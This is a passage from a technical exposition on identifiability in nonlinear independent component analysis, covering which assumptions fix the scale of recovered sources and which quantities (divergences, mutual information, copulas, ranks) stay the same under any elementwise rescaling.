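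For counts with a Poisson distribution, the standard model for events that occur at a given rate, this seems too pessimistic. A neuron that always fires at an average of 5 spikes per interval has a variance of 5, but one that switches evenly between averages of 1 and 9 has a variance of 21. More generally, for any number r between 0 and 1,

average of r^x = average of e^(−(1 − r)·rate)

The right side is the Laplace transform of the distribution of rates, so it determines that distribution. The same holds for several neurons that fire independently given their rates. With unlimited data, one can therefore remove the Poisson noise and apply the continuous theorems to the rates. This supports the result in *Learning identifiable and interpretable latent models of high-dimensional neural activity using pi-VAE* (Zhou and Wei, 2020), which extends the iVAE theorem to Poisson counts under the same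 assumptions.

Sources are harder to recover from binary data. In *Binary Independent Component Analysis*, Hyttinen, Barin-Pacela and Hyvärinen (2021) study linear mixtures of Gaussian sources whose means and variances change between segments. Each observed variable records only whether a noisy mixture is above zero, so the mixture's scale is lost separately in every segment. They prove that with two observed variables, swapping the rows of the mixing matrix and adjusting the sources gives the same data. The data therefore can't determine which of the two variables influences the other.

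Their experiments suggest that the problem disappears with more variables, and counting the unknowns supports this. Only the correlations between pairs of mixtures give usable information about the mixing matrix. Each new segment adds one correlation and two unknown variances when there are two mixtures and two sources, but six correlations and four unknown variances when there are four of each.

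*Identifiability of Latent Variable Models with Flexible Latent Distributions* (Cui and Xu, 2026) bounds the ambiguity for binary data without an auxiliary variable. In its model, the probability that a variable equals 1 is a known increasing function of a weighted sum of the sources, whose joint distribution is unknown. For almost every choice of weights, a slightly different choice fits equally well if the source distribution changes to match. But under regularity conditions, apart from a rotation of the sources, the possible difference between such weights shrinks faster than any power of 1/p as the number of variables p grows. Removing the rotation requires further assumptions, such as independent non-Gaussian sources. The result also relies on the weighted sum, so it doesn't restore the withdrawn claim for iVAE's nonlinear decoder.

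## Assumptions that reduce the freedom to sign flips or remove it

A model that assumes Gaussian sources but learns their means and variances leaves a multiplier and a shift undetermined for each source. Stronger assumptions can leave only the order and signs of the sources undetermined, or leave nothing undetermined. The reliability of the recovered scale then depends on those assumptions.

### Sparse mixing and constant volume

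Zheng, Ng and Zhang (2022), in *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA*, restrict the mixing function instead of using an auxiliary variable. Their main condition, structural sparsity, requires that for every source, some set of observed variables has only that source in common. The table gives an example.

| Observed variable | Sources it depends on |
|---|---|
| x_1 | s_1, s_2 |
| x_2 | s_2, s_3 |
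| x_3 | s_1, s_3 |

Only s_1 affects both x_1 and x_3, only s_2 affects both x_1 and x_2, and only s_3 affects both x_2 and x_3. (With two sources and two observed variables the condition is much harsher. Each variable must then depend on a single source, so nothing is mixed.)

Among the mixing functions that fit the data, the method looks for one with as few dependencies as possible. The table has six dependencies. If we replaced s_1 and s_2 with two blends of them, x_2 and x_3 would generally depend on both blends as well as on s_3, bringing the total to eight. Under a further technical condition, which requires the Jacobian to vary enough from point to point, the theorem guarantees that the method recovers the sources up to a permutation and an elementwise invertible transformation.

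Sparsity can't restrict the scale, because a variable that doesn't depend on s_3 doesn't depend on the cube of s_3 either. Zheng and colleagues therefore add a corollary that also assumes the sources are Gaussian and the mixing function preserves volume. These assumptions leave only elementwise linear changes.

A function preserves volume if its Jacobian determinant is 1 or −1 everywhere. The earlier example x_1 = s_1 + s_2², x_2 = s_2 does so, since it slides points sideways without changing any area. If the true and the fitted mixing functions both preserve volume, the elementwise transformation between their sources must satisfy

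|h_1′(s_1)| · ... · |h_n′(s_n)| = 1

Changing s_1 alone affects only the first factor, so that factor must be constant and h_1 must be linear, apart from a shift. The same argument applies to the other sources.

This argument doesn't depend on the Gaussian assumption. If the true and fitted sources are both Gaussian, the assumption about volume isn't needed, because the only continuous one-to-one functions that turn one Gaussian into another are linear. So either assumption is enough if the fitted model shares it.

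Volume preservation is an awkward claim about the world because it depends on how we record the observations. A function that preserves volume when a sensor outputs x_1 generally doesn't when the sensor outputs the logarithm of x_1. The assumption therefore replaces a choice of scale for the sources with a choice of scale for the sensors.

### Sources that mostly stay put

In *Towards Nonlinear Disentanglement in Natural Data with Temporal Sparse Coding*, Klindt, Schott and colleagues (2020) first measured how the position and size of object outlines changed over time, using over 300,000 transitions extracted from YouTube videos and driving footage. Most changes were small and a few were large.

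Their model describes pairs of observations. In the first of each pair, every source is a standard Gaussian. The step to the second has a density proportional to

exp(−λ·|s_i′ − s_i|^α)

where s_i and s_i′ are the two values. The rate λ sets the typical size of a step. The shape α is 2 for Gaussian steps and 1 for Laplacian ones, and smaller values make the steps sparser. The theorem assumes that α is below 2, that the model uses the true α and λ, and that the mixing functions are injective and differentiable almost everywhere. Any two models that fit perfectly then differ only by a permutation and sign flips.

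The proof is short for α = 1. Let h be the transformation from true to recovered sources. Write L(s) for the sum of the squared source values and D(s, s′) for the sum of the absolute steps. The transformation must preserve the distribution of single observations and that of pairs. When we combine the two conditions, the Jacobian determinants cancel:

λ·[D(h(s), h(s′)) − D(s, s′)] = [L(h(s′)) − L(s′)]/2

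1. Set s = s′. Both distances are zero, so L(h(s′)) = L(s′) for every s′.
2. The right side is therefore always zero, so h preserves D for every pair of points.
3. By a theorem of Mazur and Ulam, such a map is linear apart from a shift. Step 1 rules out a shift, because L(h(0)) must be 0.
4. A step of size 1 in one source must become a step for which both the sum of squares and the sum of absolute values equal 1.

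The last requirement excludes every mixture:

| Recovered step | Sum of squares | Sum of absolute values |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| (0, −1) | 1 | 1 |
| (0.8, 0.6) | 1 | 1.4 |
| (0.71, 0.71) | 1 | 1.41 |

With Gaussian steps, D would itself be a sum of squares, and every rotation would pass.

The remaining ambiguities are the changes to the sources that leave the assumed distribution the same. Sign flips remain possible because upward and downward steps are equally likely, and reordering remains possible because every source has the same rate. Sign flips would be ruled out if large upward steps were known to be more common than large downward ones, and swapping sources would be ruled out if they had different known rates.

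By the same principle, whenever the source distribution is known, the only remaining freedom is in the transformations that leave that distribution unchanged. The distribution of single observations still allows many of these, such as mapping the sources to Gaussians, rotating them and mapping them back. Far fewer transformations preserve the joint distribution of pairs of observations, because it determines a distance between every two points that they must also preserve.

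Klindt and colleagues built the assumption into a variational autoencoder called SlowVAE. They set α to 1 for convenience, although about 0.5 fitted the measured transitions best, and chose λ by a search that didn't use the true sources. On outlines of pedestrians in frames 0.15 seconds apart, SlowVAE reached an MCC of 79.6%, compared with 67.6% for Ada-GVAE, another method for pairs of images, and 58.5% for permutation-contrastive learning. On artificial shapes that moved as the measured objects did, SlowVAE scored 49.1% and permutation-contrastive learning scored 51.7%.

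A version with Gaussian steps did much worse on the benchmarks, as the theory predicts. But the mean correlation coefficient (MCC) used rank correlation, which stays the same when a recovered source is transformed by any increasing function. The scores are therefore evidence about whether the sources were separated, and do not test the theorem's stronger claim about their scale.

### Contrastive learning with a known distance

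Contrastive learning trains an encoder to place related observations close together. Each observation has a partner, such as a nearby video frame, and the encoder has to make the partner easy to pick out from many random observations. *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process* (Zimmermann, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) shows when this training recovers the sources.

They assume that the sources are uniformly distributed over a known kind of region and that the partner's sources s̃ have a density proportional to exp(−δ(s, s̃)), where δ is a distance. The encoder measures closeness with a distance of its own. As the number of random observations grows, the training loss approaches the cross-entropy between the true distribution of partners and the one the encoder implies, which is smallest when the two match. If both use the same δ, a match means that

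δ(h(s), h(s̃)) = δ(s, s̃)

up to a constant factor. So h again has to preserve distances, and what remains depends on the distance:

| Region | Distance or similarity | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Sphere | Angle between points | Rotations and reflections |
| Convex region, such as a box | Any distance based on a norm | Affine changes |
| Convex region | Sum of α-th powers of the steps, α at least 1 and not 2 | Permutations, sign flips and a constant rescaling |

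In simulations with ten sources, Zimmermann and colleagues drew the true sources from a box and varied the assumptions.

| True steps | Steps assumed by the encoder | Encoder's output | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplacian | Laplacian | Confined to a box | 98.6% |
| Gaussian | Gaussian | Confined to a box | 99.8% |
| Gaussian | Gaussian | Unbounded | 58.3% |

The last two rows show the role of symmetry. Gaussian steps look the same after any rotation, but a box doesn't, so confining the output to a box removes the rotations that the steps allow. Without the box, a linear regression between the true and recovered sources still explained 99.6% of the variance. The encoder had undone the nonlinear part of the mixing and left a rotation.

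The result also held for rendered images of an object with ten sources, including its position, rotation and colour. With suitable partners and outputs confined to a box, the MCC was 98.3%. It was 46.3% with a common method that uses altered copies of the same image as partners and places the outputs on a sphere. The distance-based guarantee therefore doesn't carry over to contrastive encoders in general.

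### A kink that smooth mixing can't produce

In *Kinks vs. Smoothness*, Manring and Huang (2026) assume that all sources are independent and share one known distribution, whose log-density consists of a finite number of smooth pieces that meet at one or more kinks. The Laplace distribution, with density proportional to exp(−|s|), has a kink at zero. The mixing function and its inverse must be real-analytic, meaning that each equals its Taylor series near every point, so its values on any small region determine it everywhere. This approach needs neither an auxiliary variable nor pairs.

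Let h again lead from the true to the recovered sources. Both have the Laplace distribution, so the change-of-variables formula gives

|h_1(s)| + ... + |h_n(s)| − |s_1| − ... − |s_n| = log |det J_h(s)|

The right side is real-analytic and has no kinks. On the left, |s_1| has a kink wherever s_1 = 0, and only another term can cancel it. So some h_l must also be zero wherever s_1 is, and we can write h_l = r·s_1, where r is real-analytic and never zero. Suppose that r is positive. The two terms then combine to

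|h_l| − |s_1| = |s_1|·(r − 1)

This equals s_1·(r − 1) for positive s_1 and −s_1·(r − 1) for negative s_1. A real-analytic function can't switch formulas at zero, so the two formulas must agree, and r must equal 1 everywhere. If r is negative, the same argument shows that it equals −1. The recovered coordinate is therefore s_1 or −s_1.

Manring and Huang state that the sources are recovered up to a signed permutation and a translation. Because the density is known, a source cannot be shifted alone, since that would move the density's kink. A shift can only accompany a reversal about a centre other than zero, and a reversal is possible only if the density is symmetric. With an asymmetric Laplace density, only the order of the sources remains undetermined.

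In simulations with 25 Laplacian sources and 5,000 samples, the method reached an MCC of 0.95 for one type of mixing and 0.92 for another. Gaussian sources, which have no kink, scored about 0.42. With five sources, networks built from real-analytic functions scored between 0.83 and 0.95, while networks built from leaky ReLU, which has a kink itself, scored 0.14 or less. Even a rotation of five uncorrelated sources of equal variance scores at least 0.2, so the leaky ReLU networks had probably failed to learn the data at all, which weakens the comparison.

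A more serious problem appeared with sources that have a bounded range. Triangular and truncated Laplace densities meet the theorem's assumptions, yet they scored about 0.4 with 25 sources. Manring and Huang explain that on a bounded range, real-analytic functions can approximate the forbidden mixing maps arbitrarily closely, so wrong solutions can fit almost as well as the unique exact one. They consider the ordinary Laplace distribution exempt because its range is unbounded. But any finite sample from it also lies in a bounded range, so its good scores must depend partly on which functions the networks learn easily.

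### Known distributions in several environments

Xi and Bloem-Reddy obtain strong identifiability, in which even the order and sign of the sources are determined, by fixing the source distributions before they fit the mixing function. Their theorem applies to data from several environments, which correspond to values of u. The sources have an exponential-family distribution with K sufficient statistics in total, and the analyst sets the multipliers for K + 1 environments in advance. The mixing function only has to be injective.

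Consider two Gaussian sources with variance 1 and these means:

| Environment | Mean of s_1 | Mean of s_2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 |

The logarithm of the density ratio between environments 1 and 0 is s_1 − 1/2, so the ratio at any observation determines its s_1. For example, an observation that is 4.48 times as probable in environment 1 as in environment 0 has a log ratio of 1.5, so its s_1 is 2. The density ratio between environments 2 and 0 gives s_2 in the same way. Fixing the means also rules out the rotations that remain possible when the model learns the means. A rotation by 45 degrees, for example, would move the mean of environment 1 from its fixed value of (1, 0) to (0.71, 0.71).

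For the general case, let q(s) be the list of K statistics and λ(e) the list of their known multipliers in environment e. If h preserves the source distribution in every environment, subtracting the log-densities for environment 0 cancels everything that doesn't depend on e:

[λ(e) − λ(0)]·q(s) = [λ(e) − λ(0)]·q(h(s))

With K linearly independent differences, q(h(s)) must equal q(s). In the iVAE theorem the multipliers were unknown, so q(h(s)) and q(s) were related only through a matrix A and a constant d. Here A is the identity matrix and d is zero. If the statistics determine the sources, h is therefore the identity, but if the only statistics are squares, the signs of the sources remain undetermined.

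### Triangular mixing

The other strongly identifiable model of Xi and Bloem-Reddy needs only one environment and a fixed source distribution with positive density everywhere. It restricts the mixing function to a triangular form:

x_1 = f_1(s_1)
x_2 = f_2(s_1, s_2)
x_3 = f_3(s_1, s_2, s_3)

and so on, where each f_i increases with s_i. If two such functions fit the data, the transformation between their sources is also triangular and increasing. Its first coordinate is an increasing function of s_1 that preserves the distribution of s_1. It must keep every value at its percentile, so it changes nothing. Given s_1, the same argument applies to s_2, and then to each later source.

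These are the steps of the Darmois construction, whose result depends on the order of the readings. The triangular assumption in effect says which order is correct. In the earlier example, where one reading is loudness + brightness and the other is brightness alone, an analyst who chose the wrong order would recover the total and brightness's share of it. The resulting model would be just as strongly identifiable as the one with the correct order and would fit just as well.

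More data cannot reveal the mistake either, because triangular increasing maps can turn any distribution with positive density into any other, so the model can fit any such distribution. Strong identifiability guarantees that two analysts with the same assumptions get the same answer, but not that the answer is right.

### Is the unit only a convention?

One objection to all of these results is that an assumed distribution fixes the scale only by stipulation. In the three-environment example, a second analyst could double every assumed mean and standard deviation and get coordinates twice as large with the same fit. A third could assume lognormal sources and change the coordinates nonlinearly. The theorem guarantees a unique solution under each analyst's assumptions, but the three solutions differ.

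The data determine how many standard deviations separate the environments, although the objection is correct that the size of a standard deviation is a choice. With means of 0 and 1 and a variance of 1, the log density ratio between the first two environments should have variance 1 within environment 0. A classifier can estimate that variance from the observations. If it is 4, the environments lie two standard deviations apart, and the declared means are wrong in any unit.

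A shared choice is also useful, even if it is arbitrary. If two laboratories fix the same distributions and their assumptions hold, a source value of 2 means the same thing in both. If they fix different distributions, they can convert values from one to the other by matching percentiles. The table shows this conversion for a single source that one laboratory declares standard Gaussian and the other declares Laplacian with density exp(−|s|)/2, if they agree on its direction.

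| Gaussian value | Laplacian value | Size of the last Laplacian step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | |
| 1 | 1.15 | 1.15 |
| 2 | 3.09 | 1.94 |
| 3 | 5.91 | 2.82 |

Steps that are equal on one laboratory's scale get larger on the other's, so neither laboratory can report "the effect doubles" as a finding about the source alone.

Xi and Bloem-Reddy allow a model to learn the source distributions first, provided that the analyst freezes them at some point during training and publishes the frozen parameters. Without publication, two groups that each learn and freeze their own distributions may end up with different scales. After freezing, the analyst can add new environments without changing the scale, because the frozen distributions fix it.

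In Manring and Huang's test on daily stock returns of 15 companies, assuming a Laplace distribution made the recovered sources agree more across training runs. They trained ten models from different random starting points and compared the sources recovered by each pair of models. The average MCC was 0.87 with a Laplace distribution and at most 0.52 with the alternatives. Nobody knows the true sources of stock returns, so the test measures only consistency. The kink in the Laplace density also doesn't justify the scale that the Laplace assumption gives a source. Replacing s by s + s³ keeps the mixing real-analytic and gives the source a different density that also has a kink.

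Evidence supports some assumptions about scale. SlowVAE's model implies that steps have the same distribution at every level of a source, and very few scales have this property. For example, when loudness increases by 0.1, its cube increases by 0.33 if the loudness starts at 1 and by 2.79 if it starts at 3. A change of scale h divides the density of a zero-length step by |h′(s)|, so that density stays the same at every level only if |h′(s)| is constant. If such a scale exists, the data therefore determine it except for its unit, direction and starting point, and only the unit variance and zero mean are conventions.

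Klindt and colleagues' measurements support part of this assumption. Their histograms pool objects at all positions and sizes, so they show that steps are sparse but not that their distribution is the same at every position and size. This seems doubtful for size, because the outline of a person walking towards a camera grows faster as the person gets closer. If walking speed doesn't depend on distance, the scale with uniform steps is the reciprocal of apparent size, which is proportional to distance. An analyst who expected a "size" coordinate would then have recovered distance, on a scale that the data support.

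The case is strongest when someone has measured the source distribution independently. Suppose a model learns from photographs of faces taken in several towns, and a census gives the age distribution in each town. Fixing the age source's distributions to the census figures would express the age coordinate in years, even though nobody recorded the ages of the people photographed. This works only if those people are representative of their towns and the model also specifies the correct distributions for its other sources, which the census does not provide.

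## Quantities that survive any elementwise change of scale

An analyst with census figures can express a recovered age in years, but most analysts have no comparable data. They can still draw conclusions that don't depend on a choice of scale by using only invariants, quantities that have the same value in every model of the equivalence class. For the general theorems with an auxiliary variable, an invariant must keep its value under every permutation and every elementwise invertible transformation h.

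### A test for invariants

A quantity is invariant if its value, computed from the sources, stays the same after applying any h to them, so a single h that changes the value rules the quantity out. For example, the clips with brightness 1, 2 and 4 had recovered coordinates −ln(brightness) of 0, −0.69 and −1.39. Their mean is 2.33 on the true scale and −0.69 on the recovered one, so the mean isn't invariant. The clip with brightness 2 lies between the other two on both scales, and the same is true for every continuous h.

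Xi and Bloem-Reddy apply this kind of test to whole procedures, which they call tasks. A task is identifiable if two research groups whose models fit the data equally well always get the same output. One common task is to add a fixed amount to a source and generate the altered observation. Suppose one group measures a source by brightness and another by the natural logarithm of brightness. If both add 1 to their coordinate for a clip with brightness 4, the first group gets a clip with brightness 5 and the second gets one with brightness 10.9. The outputs agree for every clip, source and amount only if the two groups' scales differ by no more than a constant shift.

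The instruction "give this clip the brightness of that one" works better. Each group looks up the other clip's value on its own scale, and both generate the same new clip. (The new combination must lie within the support.)

The undetermined order of the sources requires a similar change of wording. The question "How strongly does u affect source 2?" has no fixed answer, because another model may number the sources differently. "The source that u affects most" and "the only source that affects both x_1 and x_3" each identify the same source under any numbering. Such a description fails only when there is a tie, for instance if u affects two sources equally. An analyst can also report a value for every source, sorted from largest to smallest.

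### Invariants that need only a one-to-one function

Because h is one-to-one, two clips have the same loudness exactly when they have the same h(loudness). Every model therefore groups the clips by equal loudness in the same way, even when a source's range has gaps and h can rearrange the pieces of that range.

Elementwise changes of scale preserve dependence, independence and conditional independence, because h_1(s_1) contains the same information as s_1. Xi and Bloem-Reddy point out that some methods for causal discovery need only this information. If x_1 causes x_2 and not the other way round, x_1 should be independent of one of the two recovered sources, and the result of testing for this doesn't depend on the source's scale.

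Mutual information measures how strongly two variables depend on each other. For a source s and another variable v, it is the average of

log [p(s, v) / (p(s)·p(v))]

and it is zero exactly when they are independent. Here v could be the auxiliary variable, another source or an outside measurement. The proof of invariance in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Information measures* uses the data-processing inequality, by which no function of s can contain more information about v than s itself does. Applying the inequality to h and then to its inverse gives

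I(s; v) ≥ I(h(s); v) ≥ I(h⁻¹(h(s)); v) = I(s; v)

The two ends are equal, so the middle term equals them too. *Estimating Mutual Information* gives a more direct proof for smooth changes. Stretching the scale of s multiplies p(s, v) and p(s) by the same factor, which cancels in the ratio. In *Beyond Normal*, Czyż, Grabowski and colleagues (2023) prove the result for any continuous one-to-one function, even when the variables have no densities. They divide the range of s into pieces and note that h maps each piece to one with the same probability.

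Divergences measure how far apart two distributions are, such as the distributions of one source under two values of u. A large family of them, the f-divergences, has the form

D(p, q) = ∫ q(s)·g(p(s)/q(s)) ds

where g is a convex function with g(1) = 0. The choice g(z) = z·log z gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(p/q) over samples from p. Let t = h(s), and let r be the inverse of h. On the new scale, both densities acquire the factor |r′(t)|, which cancels inside g. Outside g, the same factor accounts for the change from ds to dt, so the integral stays the same. *Machine Learning for Inverse Problems and Data Assimilation* (2024) proves this for maps with a positive Jacobian determinant, which for a single source means an increasing h. The absolute value extends the argument to reversals.

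Qiao and Minematsu (2008), in *f-Divergence is a Generalized Invariant Measure Between Distributions*, also prove a converse, that among all measures of the form ∫ q·G(p, q) ds, only the f-divergences are unchanged by every invertible transformation. A change of scale can multiply both densities at a point by any common factor, so G can depend only on their ratio.

For speech recognition, Qiao and Minematsu modelled the difference between two speakers' voices as an invertible distortion and represented each utterance by the divergences between its parts. On strings of Japanese vowels from speakers absent from the training data, a simple Gaussian classifier was right 96.4% of the time with the Bhattacharyya distance B and 56.6% with the Hellinger distance. Both distances are invariant to invertible distortions, and Qiao and Minematsu compute the Hellinger distance as 1 − e^(−B), so each determines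 the other. The classifier's accuracy therefore depended on the scale of the divergences, even though rescaling the speech features doesn't change them.

For the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the invariants of the separate sources add up to something an analyst can measure without recovering any source. The sources are independent given u, so the divergence between their joint distributions is the sum of the individual divergences. The mixing function is invertible, so the observations have the same divergence:

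D(p(x | u_1), p(x | u_0)) = Σ_i D(p(s_i | u_1), p(s_i | u_0))

The total effect of u is thus a property of the observations, and recovering the sources shows how it divides among them.

Agreement on these quantities doesn't prove that a recovered coordinate is a one-to-one function of the source. MIT OpenCourseWare gives the example of a Gaussian and a Laplace distribution, whose divergence stays the same when values are replaced by their absolute values. Both distributions are symmetric around zero, so a value's sign carries no information about which one it came from. Similarly, time-contrastive learning returns the squares of symmetric sources, and these keep the full divergence between segments and the full mutual information with the segment label.

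The list of observed variables that each source affects is also invariant, which is why sparse mixing couldn't restrict the scale. A smooth change of scale multiplies the s_3 column of the mixing function's Jacobian by r_3′, which is never zero. This changes the sizes of the non-zero entries but not which entries are zero.

### One pair of Gaussians on two scales

Suppose that a source s follows N(0, 1) in one segment and N(1, 1) in another of equal length, where N(m, v) is a Gaussian with mean m and variance v. The log ratio of the first density to the second is 1/2 − s. Its average over the first segment is 1/2, which is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions.

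If the recovered coordinate is t = e^s, its density is the Gaussian density at ln t divided by t. The factor 1/t cancels in the ratio, whose logarithm is 1/2 − ln t. Since ln t = s, the average is again 0.5. The table compares this divergence with other quantities.

| Quantity | s | t = e^s |
|---|---|---|
| Kullback–Leibler divergence | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Mutual information with the segment label | 0.11 | 0.11 |
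| Chance that a value from the N(1, 1) segment exceeds one from the other | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Means | 0 and 1 | 1.65 and 4.48 |
| Variances | 1 and 1 | 4.67 and 34.5 |
| Differential entropies | 1.42 and 1.42 | 1.42 and 2.42 |
| Skewness | 0 and 0 | 6.18 and 6.18 |

The segments differ only in their mean on the scale of s, but on the scale of t the variance is more than seven times as large in one segment as in the other. Both descriptions are correct, so whether u changes a source's mean or its variance depends on the scale used.

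Differential entropy, the average of −ln p(s), changes because it contains a single density, so nothing cancels the stretching factor. It changes by the average of ln |h′(s)|, which for the exponential function is the average of s. The entropy therefore stays the same in the segment with mean 0 and rises by 1 in the other.

The computed value of an invariant can also change if the formula assumes a particular distribution. Putting the means and variances of t into the formula for the divergence between two Gaussians gives 0.68 instead of 0.5, because t isn't Gaussian.

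Estimates of mutual information from a limited sample can also change. Czyż and colleagues lengthened the tails of Gaussian variables by raising the absolute value of each observation to a power k and keeping its sign, which leaves the mutual information unchanged. Several common estimators were almost exact when k was close to 1 but got worse at larger k, even though Czyż and colleagues had first scaled every variable to mean zero and variance one. In *Estimating Mutual Information*, one estimator performed poorly on a sharply peaked distribution but very well on the logarithms of the same values. Czyż and colleagues note that this sensitivity matters for nonlinear ICA, where a measure of success should be robust to the remaining ambiguity in practice as well as in theory.

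### Invariants that need a monotone function

If h is increasing, s ≤ a exactly when h(s) ≤ h(a), so every clip has the same percentile on both scales. If h is decreasing, a clip at the 90th percentile moves to the 10th, and the 0.76 in the table would become 0.24 if the recovered coordinate were e^(−s). In both cases, the brightest tenth of the clips is at one end of the coordinate, and the clip with the median brightness remains the median.

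A one-to-one function does not always preserve percentiles. In the earlier example with a gap between night and daytime brightness, one possible coordinate reversed the scale for daytime scenes only, replacing brightness with 5 − brightness. Scenes with brightness 0.2, 2.2 and 2.8 get the coordinates 0.2, 2.8 and 2.2, so a different scene is now in the middle. The mutual information between that source and u would stay the same.

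Percentiles also lead to an invariant description of how several variables depend on each other. Replace each variable with its percentile, written as a fraction between 0 and 1. The joint distribution of these fractions is called the copula. For two variables with percentiles U_1 and U_2, it is the function

C(a, b) = P(U_1 ≤ a, U_2 ≤ b)

Koike, Lin and Wang (2023), in *Invariant correlation under marginal transforms*, define it equivalently as the function that turns the separate distribution functions into the joint one, and note that it is unique when the variables are continuous. Increasing changes of scale leave every percentile alone, so they leave the copula alone. A decreasing change of the first variable replaces U_1 with 1 − U_1, which gives the copula

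C′(a, b) = b − C(1 − a, b)

*Multivariate copulas* calls this a partial reflection, and *Multivariate Measures of Concordance for Copulas and their Marginals* (2010) treats it as one of the basic symmetries of copulas. Nonlinear ICA identifies sources only up to such reflections.

The sources are independent given u, so their copula is a·b. Reflection leaves this copula unchanged, since b − (1 − a)·b = a·b. Copulas are more informative about sources that depend on each other over the whole data set, such as loudness and brightness in a film with loud, bright fight scenes. They also describe how a source relates to an outside measurement, such as an audience rating.

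Spearman's rank correlation depends only on the copula, and reversing one variable flips the correlation's sign. For two sources, the data therefore determine the strength of the rank correlation but not whether it is positive or negative. With three sources, reversing one flips the signs of two of the three pairwise correlations, so the product of the three signs stays the same. If loudness, brightness and camera speed are all positively correlated with each other in one model, two of the correlations may be negative in another model of the same data, but exactly one or all three cannot be.

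Mutual information between continuous variables also depends only on their copula. *Estimation of Rényi Entropy and Mutual Information Based on Generalized Nearest-Neighbor Graphs* (2010) shows that it equals minus the joint entropy of the variables' percentiles. The paper's estimator replaces the values with percentiles estimated from the sample, then estimates their joint entropy. Increasing changes of scale don't affect the result, even for a small sample, because they leave the estimated percentiles unchanged. However, these percentiles are not independent across observations, which makes the estimator harder to analyse.

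### Why ranks are all that survives in a sample

If a finite sample of a source has no two equal values, only the ranks of those values survive every monotone change, and a decreasing change reverses them.

Brightness levels of 1, 2 and 4 for three clips have the same ranks as the values 10, 11 and 500 for the same clips. If one set is plotted against the other, the points rise from left to right, so a smooth increasing curve can pass through all of them. That curve is one of the allowed functions h, so an invariant must have the same value for both sets. The same is true for any two sets with the same ranks, so an invariant can depend only on the ranks. If the ranks are reversed, a decreasing curve passes through the points, so an invariant also can't depend on the direction of the ranks.

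Three clips can have six orders, which form three pairs of opposites, each with a different clip in the middle. For the brightness levels 1, 2 and 4, only the fact that the clip with brightness 2 is between the others survives. Ten clips have 10!/2 = 1,814,400 distinguishable orders, so larger samples retain far more information.

Statisticians call a quantity of this kind a maximal invariant, because every other invariant is a function of it. *Group invariance of f-divergences and the Fisher–Rao distance* (2026) applies the idea to pairs of distributions. For instance, if two distributions differ only in location, a divergence that stays the same when both are shifted by the same amount can depend only on their relative position.

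With several sources, the maximal invariant is a table of ranks with one row per source and one column per observation, where each row can be reversed separately and the rows can come in any order. An analyst can use this table to compute rank correlations between sources and, if the columns are labelled with their values of u, to compare a source between segments. The table covers only the source values, so an analyst who also uses the learned mixing function can obtain further invariants, including lengths measured in observation space.

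If h only has to be one-to-one, it may not preserve even the ranks. For any two lists of distinct numbers of the same length, some one-to-one function turns the first into the second, so only the information about which observations share a value survives.

The ranks of a single source contain no information on their own about its distribution. Any sample of ten distinct values has the ranks 1 to 10, whether it comes from a Gaussian or from a distribution with five peaks. This is the sample version of the fact that an elementwise function can give a coordinate any continuous distribution. A useful invariant therefore has to relate the source to something else, such as the auxiliary variable, another source or particular observations.

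### What changes with the scale

The two Gaussians have already provided counterexamples for the mean, variance, differential entropy and skewness. The next table adds several more.

| Quantity | On one scale | On another |
|---|---|---|
| Gaps between brightness levels 1, 2 and 4 | 1 and 2 | 0.69 and 0.69 (logarithms) |
| Ratios of neighbouring levels | 2 and 2 | 1.5 and 1.67 (after adding 1) |
| The clip whose coordinate is zero | None | The clip with brightness 1 (logarithms) |
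| Peaks in the density of a Gaussian source | One | Two (after the change described below) |
| Pearson correlation of two Gaussian variables | 0.5 | 0.38 (both exponentiated) |

Even an increasing h can reverse the order of two averages. Suppose one scene has clips with brightness 1 and 4, and another has clips with brightness 2 and 2.5. The first scene has the higher average brightness, 2.5 against 2.25, but the lower average on a logarithmic scale, 0.69 against 0.80. Comparing percentiles avoids this problem. If one scene is brighter at every percentile, its average is higher on every increasing scale.

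Czyż and colleagues produce a second peak by applying an increasing function that replaces each Gaussian value with the value at the same percentile of a mixture of two Gaussians. Someone who saw the two peaks might conclude that the observations come in two types, although the original density had only one peak. A gap in a source's range survives any continuous one-to-one change with a continuous inverse, because such a change can't join two separate pieces or split a connected one. With limited data, though, a gap can be hard to distinguish from a region where values are rare.

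Elementwise changes of scale almost always alter Pearson correlation. Koike and colleagues studied which pairs of variables keep the same correlation when the same function acts on both. If the variables are continuous and can trade places without changing their joint distribution, they must either be independent, or be equal with some fixed probability and otherwise independent draws from the same distribution. Allowing only increasing functions adds no other continuous examples. In nonlinear ICA, each source can undergo a different change, so even the pairs that are sometimes equal don't keep their correlation. For example, if two variables are equal with probability 0.5, their correlation is 0.5, but cubing just one of them lowers it.

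Any non-zero Pearson correlation between continuous variables is therefore altered by at least one of the allowed changes, and a zero correlation stays zero under all of them only if the variables are independent. Variables with just two values are an exception, because any one-to-one change of two values matches a linear one. The correlation between two such variables can change only in sign.

In the Gaussian example, exponentiating both variables lowers the Pearson correlation from 0.5 to 0.38, while the rank correlation stays at 0.48 and the mutual information at 0.14. If the original correlation is −0.5, exponentiating changes it to −0.23. Reversing the sign of a source before a nonlinear rescaling can therefore change the size of the Pearson correlation as well as its sign.

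Whether additivity survives a change of scale depends on the direction of the effects. Suppose a clip starts at a loudness of 1, music adds 1, and a crowd adds 2.

| Clip | Loudness | Logarithm | Cube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Music | 2 | 0.69 | 8 |
| Crowd | 3 | 1.10 | 27 |
| Both | 4 | 1.39 | 64 |

On the scale of loudness, music has the same effect with or without a crowd. On the logarithmic scale, the crowd reduces the effect of music from 0.69 to 0.29, and on the cubed scale, the crowd increases it from 7 to 37. Whether two causes reinforce or weaken each other's effect on a source therefore depends on the scale. However, if music made clips louder without a crowd and quieter with one, that reversal would survive any monotone change of scale, because it depends only on the order of the values.

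Changing the scale of the sources can't make additive effects on an observed variable interact. If x_1 = a(s_1) + b(s_2), then x_1 is still a function of one recovered coordinate plus a function of the other, though the two functions change shape. Changing the scale of x_1 could create an interaction, but x_1 is observed, so its scale is known.

Zero has no special meaning on a recovered scale. An analyst who treats positive values as "present" and negative ones as "absent" is using a boundary that another model could place anywhere. The data can still distinguish a particular value. If a third of the audio clips are completely silent, those clips share one loudness value in every model, though that value may not be zero.

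## Distances measured in the observations

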